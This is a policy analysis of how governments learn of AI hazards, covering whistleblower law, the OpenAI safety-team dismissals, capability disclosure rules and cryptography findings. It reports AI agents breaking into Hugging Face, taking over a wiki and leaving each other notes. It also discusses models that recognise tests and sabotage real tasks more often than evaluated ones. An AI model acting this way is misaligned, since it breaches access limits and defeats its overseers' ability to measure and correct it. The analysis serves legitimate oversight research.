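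A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a dangerous but legal product may not have this immunity. SB 53's ban on retaliation might prevent the company from suing, but including technical details in the report would still be risky.

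Employees also depend on the company for future income. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares. The federal bill provides for double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes shares. For an engineer at that level who lost a year's pay, it would come to about $1.1 million with shares or $480,000 to $620,000 without them. While the company is private, staff can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale, so it has influence even over former employees. Foreign employees can lose their right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

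Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, which makes retaliation difficult to prove. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Reporting internally isn't necessarily safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, gave the company's board a memo about protecting its models from espionage. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relates his account that the human resources department then officially warned him for doing so.

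### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such disclosures. The publication Transformer found the policy quite general, with little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. Reports go to OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any resulting claim.

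By October 2024, Anthropic had promised in its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, and that complaints about that officer would go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. These promises addressed two of the main complaints about OpenAI, the conflict of interest in its legal team and the agreements that silenced former staff. But the reporting channel was for breaches of the policy, so it did not obviously cover a danger that Anthropic had not anticipated when writing it.

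In late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was also about to publish a full whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, who founded a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed Anthropic's doing so without being forced by a scandal or a regulator. He also wanted companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether employees trust a reporting channel enough to use it or whether it solves the problems they report.

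### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR. Wang was a programme manager. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they replied with a four-page letter on 8 October.

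Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the fullest account of what the three dismissed researchers say. Korbak says that OpenAI's reason, given verbally and not in writing, was "the way I communicated with METR". Wang says that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also deny leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The site published an article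 on the subject on 1 September.

OpenAI describes a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its information-handling rules. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It has not published its evidence.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to outside investigators might share more than a manager had approved. An outsider can't tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the rules, the messages and how the company treated similar breaches by other staff.

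SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if the dismissal was entirely about METR. METR is an independent evaluator, not a federal authority, the Attorney General or a manager, so telling it about a danger would not count as a protected disclosure. The dismissals could also affect what regulators learn later. The three fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting what outside investigators can see, and they warn in their letter that current employees are now afraid to speak.

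### What insiders told lawmakers

Jacob Coxon, the employee who had the most influence on lawmakers in 2026, did not reveal a particular incident. He left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days and united three senators with very different views on AI behind one piece of legislation. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) says he warned about AI escaping human control.

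Coxon agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also planned to attend, and Kokotajlo was listed as an expected witness. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) includes a video about testimony from an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Coxon. According to the video's title, the witness "doubles down" on the warning. None of this coverage mentions an undisclosed incident, a hidden test result or a broken rule.

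A general warning can still be useful. Coxon knew how two frontier developers worked, and the response in Congress shows how much weight politicians gave to that. But an opinion about where an industry is heading is harder for an agency to investigate than a particular test, whose records it could demand. The dismissed researchers raised a concern that was easier to check, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its most advanced models, but they addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, not lawmakers.

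### One worrying test result

Suppose Ana tests models for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. She finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with spreading a deadly disease after a simple jailbreak. Her managers plan to let all staff use the model next week and to release it next month. As far as she knows, the company has broken no American law.

| Law | Would it protect her? | Whom could she tell? |
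|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No, because she knows of no violation | – |
| SB 53 | Probably | The Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers, the internal channel |
| New York's general law, if she worked there | Probably | Her managers or a public body |
| The federal bill, if it passed | Yes, if the company had failed to respond appropriately | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, her managers |
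| The EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Yes, if she reasonably believed that the company had breached the AI Act | Her company, the authorities and, as a last resort, the public |

Under SB 53, Ana has a strong case. Assessing such risks is her job, biological weapons are on the law's list, and more than 50 people could plausibly die. She would normally tell her manager first, but the company might argue that reporting test results is part of her job and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch warn that states don't consistently protect this kind of report. California's general law expressly protects it, but SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't mention it. She could use the anonymous channel instead, but if only three people ran the test, her managers could probably guess who wrote the report.

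If nobody acted, the employee could call the Attorney General's hotline. Describing the result would be safer than handing over the prompts and outputs, which might contain trade secrets. If she told a journalist, no American law in the table would protect her.

Her protection would be weaker if some of the facts were different. If the model gave expert help with conventional explosives, SB 53 would probably not protect her, however many people might die, because its list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not cover her, though the federal bill would. If she worked for an outside evaluator that had a partnership instead of a contract, Gitau and colleagues believe that even the federal bill would not cover her.

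Employees with weaker evidence may also lack protection. In June, OpenAI staff saw agents leaving each other notes, which was odd but did not obviously threaten 50 lives. An employee who told the Attorney General then would probably have had no protection under SB 53. The federal bill might have helped, but the employee would have had to argue that the notes revealed a specific danger when the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

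## How do governments learn of dangerous capabilities before any harm?

If Ana kept quiet, the government would not learn of her test result from incident reports either, because nobody has yet used her model to spread a disease. To hear about such a model in time, a government needs capability disclosure, which means the company has to report what the model can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California and the European Union require some disclosure of this kind. The US government relies on arrangements that are officially voluntary. It learned through private talks in 2026 that AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

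### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose one person in a million would try to use a certain model for mass harm. If 3,000 employees have access to it, the chance that any of them tries is about 0.3%. If 300 million people use it after release, about 300 will try. The company could truthfully report no incidents for months before the release, but a regulator could infer almost nothing from that record about what would happen afterward.

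Incidents give better warning of what models do without a malicious user, because such incidents can happen before a model is released. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, one of the models involved was still unreleased. Even then, the regulator learns of the behavior only after it has happened.

### What California and the EU require

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't prescribe any particular test.

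For models that only employees use, California relies on quarterly summaries that large developers send to its emergency office, Cal OES. The summaries cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", though Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes a clause that lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The public can't request these summaries.

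The developer must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. The promises in this framework are legally binding, as Kodama and Chen point out, so California holds each company to a standard that the company wrote.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report gives the test results, describes the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code is much more specific than SB 53 about test quality. According to Kodama and Chen, it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days to examine a model before release. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to read the model's written reasoning and try a version with few safeguards. Independent outsiders should also test each new model unless it is "similarly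 safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but not what it can do.

### The American rule of 2023

The United States briefly required AI companies to start reporting on their models during training. President Joe Biden imposed the requirement in an October 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold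 was 10²³ operations.

In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information every quarter. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule, so there is little evidence of how well regular reporting would have worked.

### Voluntary access in 2026

Trump signed an order of his own on 2 June 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, makes the final decision.

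A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who receive it ahead of the public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the EU's published criteria. Access has an advantage over any written report because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's.

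The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action on Fable 5 as a ban on its use by foreigners, but the whole public lost access for 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

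In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen the government pull a rival's product can't freely refuse a request. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide in secret, without authority from Congress, which models come out and who gets them first.

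The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in *Lawfare* in mid-October, reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to European officials, who have their own duty to assess the same models.

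De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks that reviewing models before release is reasonable but that the government could publish much more without giving away secrets. Export-control rules have long stated which encryption key lengths trigger a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants similar public criteria for AI, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. Instead, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of the order's basic design but thinks it should have been mandatory.

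In late September six AI companies also signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

### How early each arrangement would deliver

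The arrangements differ most in what starts the clock.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The same summary as the public | By release |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | A summary of any risk assessment | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule |
| EU model report | Test results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risk | By release in the EU |
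| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training plans, security measures and test results | From training onwards |
| US framework of 2026 (voluntary) | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

Suppose a large developer finds on 1 February that a new model can design a dangerous virus. It sends California its quarterly summary on 31 March, gives the model to trusted partners on 1 May and releases it publicly on 1 June. California would learn of the finding after 58 days if the summary mentioned it. The federal government could get access from 1 April, after 59 days. The EU's model report and California's transparency report might not arrive until 1 June, after 120 days.

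If the company kept the model for its own staff, only the quarterly summary would clearly be due.

### The cryptography discoveries

Encryption relies on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. In 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to threaten some of these assumptions. The US government learned of this months before the public did.

| Date | What the government learned or did | What the public learned |
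|---|---|---|
| 28 July | | Anthropic's model has found better attacks on two encryption methods, neither affecting systems in use |
| From the summer | AI companies privately describe unexpectedly fast progress | |
| Autumn | The NSA reportedly asks for a pause in the research | |
| 30 November | It had received Anthropic's new results before publication | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on some newer encryption methods |
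| 2 December | US agencies issue warnings | AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use |
| 3 December | | *The New York Times* reports the request for a pause |
| 5 December | | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found and reported weaknesses |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the July findings, which concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing them put no working system at risk. The later findings, however, affected cryptography that people rely on.

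VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress, and that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a more reassuring joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, that these posed no immediate threat, and that they had "promptly reported" them to the government.

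Outsiders cannot verify the word "promptly", because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery and their methods. The delay in telling the public is slightly easier to estimate. If the private talks had begun by the last day of summer, when the companies may not yet have found every weakness, at least ten weeks passed before the agencies' warning on 2 December.

No law clearly required these disclosures. The companies' statement mentions no legal duty, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked responsible conduct by the companies to the voluntary White House accord. A mathematical discovery is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. It may not belong in the internal-use summary either, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out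 without meaningful human oversight, and people could use such a discovery themselves. The EU's model report is due only at release, and these models had not been released.

The public learned what to do but little about why. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance that told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several common encryption methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them. The guidance also urged operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that the company had received a briefing on "something" and couldn't give details. He advised people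 to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that secure much of the internet.

This vagueness caused problems. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. But a full explanation could have done more harm by helping attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

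The government learned of the hazard through an official channel, but the public learned of the government's request for a pause through a leak. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that the NSA had also asked the companies to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei likewise reports a request but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December.

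The case is good evidence that companies will sometimes disclose a dangerous capability without a legal duty to do so. But this capability was unusually easy to disclose, because the flaws were in old mathematics that the companies had not written, finding them showed off the models' ability, and the companies needed to protect their own systems too. OpenAI was less forthcoming about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, an incident that reflected badly on its control of its models.

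### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks came in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models, such as measures to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

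OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. From its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

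The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

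The complaint is persuasive about the timing, because a company that interprets its own safety rule on the day it releases a model can make almost any release comply. It is harder for outsiders to determine whether the model really lacked autonomy. Still, they could argue about it only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its results, and nobody could have made a similar complaint about a confidential summary of internal use.

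Other evidence on compliance is thin. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California committee chair, found it unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, though she should have been among the first to know. In the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academics score AI companies on how much they publish, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in a year. The 2025 index changed some of the questions and added new companies, so part of the fall may be due to those changes. It also came out just before SB 53 took effect and covers subjects such as training data, which reveal little about dangerous capabilities.

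### When the model recognises the test

Even an honest company can send a regulator a misleading result if its model behaves differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

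A model might sabotage 5% of real tasks but only 0.1% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies nine tests in ten, the company will measure a sabotage rate of about 0.6%, less than an eighth of the rate on real tasks, and could report that number in good faith.

A model might also behave worse in a test than in ordinary work if it believes it is in a simulation, as some of Anthropic's models wrote during their break-ins. A regulator therefore can't correct the results by assuming that every model behaves better when tested.

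Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, at least when the model succeeds. A model that finds a working attack on an encryption method has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have held back or the testers may have prompted it poorly. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy rests on this weaker evidence. Regulators can therefore usually rely more on a report that a model is dangerous than on a report that it isn't. Independent testers would be more likely to notice a false negative if they had access to the model's reasoning and records of its ordinary use, but they could still miss one.

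### Reasons not to look

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a capability that would make the government delay the model by a month, costing the company $500 million in sales. The expected cost of the delay is $100 million, which brings the expected cost of testing to $105 million. The company could reduce this cost by skipping the test or by running a weaker one that is less likely to reveal the capability.

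SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard for the assessment. The EU code does better by specifying who should test a model and with what access. The alleged NSA request illustrates another form of the problem, since a company that expects to lose a line of research if it reports a discovery has less reason to make or report one.

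Companies also have their own reasons to look for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they test their models' cryptographic ability before release partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A dangerous capability can also be a selling point. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September, before the broad release of its Astra model, that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. These motives are weaker for a capability that no customer wants, such as skill at evading a developer's monitoring.

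A predictable review would make it less costly for a company to report its results honestly. De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit, after which the company could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it. In the example above, a guaranteed limit of one week would cut the expected cost of delay from $100 million to about $23 million.

### Secrets in one place

A government that collects descriptions of every company's most dangerous models also creates a target for spies. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the cryptography research from the companies. Giving the government a copy would give spies another place to steal it from. Officials can limit this risk by collecting only what they need. To tell people to replace an encryption method, an agency needs convincing evidence that the method is weak, but it doesn't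 need to keep complete instructions for breaking it. Officials could inspect the details at the company's offices instead of making another copy.

The choice of the NSA complicates matters because an agency that breaks codes may be tempted to keep a weakness secret and use it. In December, the NSA warned people instead. But VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for hazards like these.

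Losing commercial secrets is a more ordinary worry. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises companies to consider the risks to their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part. The order provides for confidentiality and security protections, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. These measures address accidental disclosure better than deliberate favouritism. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which he or his family had invested, and secret criteria would make this hard to detect.

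Anthropic reported the cryptographic weaknesses even though it had reason to distrust the government and tell it as little as possible. It had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, and the Commerce Department had shut down the company's best models in June.

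## What makes companies report more, and sooner?

A simple calculation helps explain why AI companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses but OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki. It also suggests which changes to the law would matter.

### When reporting pays

A company that cares only about money should report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance that someone discovers the concealment × loss if they do

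Reporting takes lawyers' time and can lead to bad publicity, delayed releases and penalties. A company that stays silent and is found out can face a fine for not reporting, as well as lawsuits, lost customers and other action by the regulator.

Suppose reporting a hazard would cost a company $50 million. If the company would lose only a $1 million fine for being caught hiding it, silence is cheaper even when it is certain to be caught. If being caught would cost $200 million in total, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is above 25%.

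Insiders raise that chance. In the earlier example of five employees who know of a hazard, there was a 23% chance that at least one would go to the authorities. If nobody else could expose the incident, the company's expected loss from staying silent is about $45 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting. Better protection or rewards raised the chance to 56%, which brings the expected loss to $111 million, so reporting is cheaper. The employees might then never need to say anything, because management would report first. Whistleblowing therefore helps enforce a reporting duty in a way that a count of tips misses. Accounting fraud fell after the SEC began paying for tips, which fits this explanation.

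If the fine is the same whether a report is a day late or a year late, a company that has missed the deadline has little reason to hurry. A fine that grew every day would encourage the company to report sooner.

### The size of the fines

The table applies each law's maximum fine to a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the actual fine would depend on the severity of the violation. New York's figure comes from The Paypers. The last column assumes that reporting costs $50 million and that the fine is the only loss from discovery.

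| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | None |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | 0.002% | None |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | More than about 3% |

This developer takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If it hid an incident, it could also break other SB 53 rules, for instance by misleading the public and ignoring its own safety framework, but three maximum fines would total only $3 million.

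A fine of this size can influence a company when reporting is cheap. If reporting a minor incident cost $100,000 in lawyers' time, a 10% chance of getting caught hiding it would make reporting worthwhile. But the incidents a regulator most needs to hear about are often the most expensive to admit.

The maximum European fine is large enough to influence whether a company reports, but the company would also consider how likely the Commission is to impose it. If it expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 33% for reporting to be worthwhile. It might also expect to win in court, since lawyers disagree about which incidents the Act covers.

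### Cruise's incomplete reports

The fines for hiding an incident can be much smaller than the company's other losses, as they were for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. On 2 October 2023, one of its robotaxis in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 miles per hour according to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*, and she was seriously injured.

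The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after such a crash. Cruise filed one report after a day and another after ten days, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, after NHTSA had discovered the omission by watching video it requested from the company. A regulator that checked only how quickly companies report would have found no problem with the first two reports.

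Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations* mentions another $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million.

The other consequences were far more serious. California took away Cruise's licence to run cars without drivers, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). NHTSA's settlement put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years, requiring it to report its mileage, traffic violations and important software changes, and to meet officials every quarter, as Insurance Journal (2024) also reported.

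It is unclear how much of this was punishment for the omission. California's motor vehicle department accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, but it also considered the cars a danger to the public, so Cruise might have lost its licence even if its report had been complete. Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.

An AI developer that filed a similar report in California would risk less, because SB 53 doesn't require a licence that the state could suspend. The threat would have to come from lawsuits, customers or the federal government. Officials would also need an equivalent of the video, such as the agents' transcripts and network logs, but SB 53 doesn't give the office that receives the reports the power to demand them.

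### Training and easier forms

Penalties do little when staff don't realise they have something to report, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in June. Training can help, and researchers have tested it on doctors in randomised trials.

The best-known trial covered every doctor in the public health service in northern Portugal. In *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned whole areas instead of individual doctors, to make it less likely that trained doctors would influence untrained colleagues nearby. They offered 1,388 doctors in four areas a one-hour visit that addressed gaps in their knowledge of reporting, and offered nothing to the 5,063 doctors in the other 11 areas.

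After adjustment for differences between the groups, the visits raised reporting about tenfold (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold. The effect was greatest in the first four months but remained statistically significant for a year. However, reporting had started very low, at 7.6 reports a year per 1,000 doctors in the trained areas. The visits added about 90, so even afterwards the average doctor filed roughly one report every ten years.

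Later trials mostly found smaller effects. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined five trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7. In a 2012 Portuguese trial, workshops roughly quadrupled reporting, while phone calls of three to eight minutes made almost no difference. Workshops multiplied the odds of a report by 17 in the first four months but by only about 3 after 16 months. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, an Israeli trial, found an even larger effect during a programme of lectures, posters and reminders. That effect then gradually declined, and only one medical centre received the programme.

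Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 studies in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* and concluded that training, combined with a reminder card and a report form, may triple reporting. One study suggested that adding questions about drug reactions to the hospital's discharge form may double it. They rated the certainty of both findings as low, and couldn't tell whether fines or financial rewards had any effect. None of the studies counted false reports, so some of the additional reports could have been false. The Portuguese trial offers some reassurance, because reports in which the drug was a likely cause rose almost ninefold.

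These results only partly apply to AI companies. A doctor who reports a drug reaction usually describes a problem with somebody else's product, whereas a developer describes its own failure. Training could help staff recognise an event and judge it correctly, but it wouldn't make reluctant managers willing to report. If the effect fades as it did among doctors, companies would need to repeat the training at least once a year. A simpler form would probably achieve little in California, where the state already asks for only a date and a few sentences.

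### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Pilots are a closer comparison than doctors, because a pilot who reports an incident often admits an error. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

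The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by promising limited immunity to people who reported incidents. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. A rule quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using reports made to the system to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

Filing a report also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets the conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation on record in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days. The time limit gives pilots a reason to report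 promptly. Pilots often file to get this protection, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, an association of private pilots.

NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. This growth doesn't prove that immunity works, because air traffic also grew and online forms made reporting easier. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone. Still, more than two million reports is a large total for a voluntary system in which people often describe their own errors.

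The European Union combined similar protection with a legal duty to report. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report dangerous events within 72 hours, including those that could have caused harm but didn't. They normally tell their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities, so the authorities may not learn of an event until six days after the pilot did. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authorities any preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

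The regulation forbids companies and authorities from using the reports to assign blame. Employers may not punish staff or contractors for what they report, and governments may not bring proceedings over accidental violations that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. These protections, known as a "just culture", don't cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Countries must also set penalties for breaking the regulation, which can make failing to report riskier than reporting an honest mistake.

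Yearly reports in the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015, when the rules took effect, to 291,458 in 2019. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the increase was larger than growth in air traffic would explain. It is less clear that the protection for people who report caused it. The Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) identified 11 countries that had not appointed the body meant to enforce that protection, and only 4 of 31 participants at an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. The clearer legal duty to report may explain much of the increase. The accident rate also fell, but the Commission couldn't determine how much the regulation had contributed.

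### Leniency and deterrence

If a company can avoid punishment by confessing, it has less reason to prevent incidents. Suppose an incident has a 20% chance of happening and would bring a $100 million fine, and a $10 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected fine is $20 million, so the company buys the safeguard. If a prompt report cancelled the whole fine, the company would save money by not buying it. If a report reduced the fine by 40%, the expected fine would be $12 million, so the safeguard would still be worth buying. A company that reported an incident would also pay $60 million instead of $100 million.

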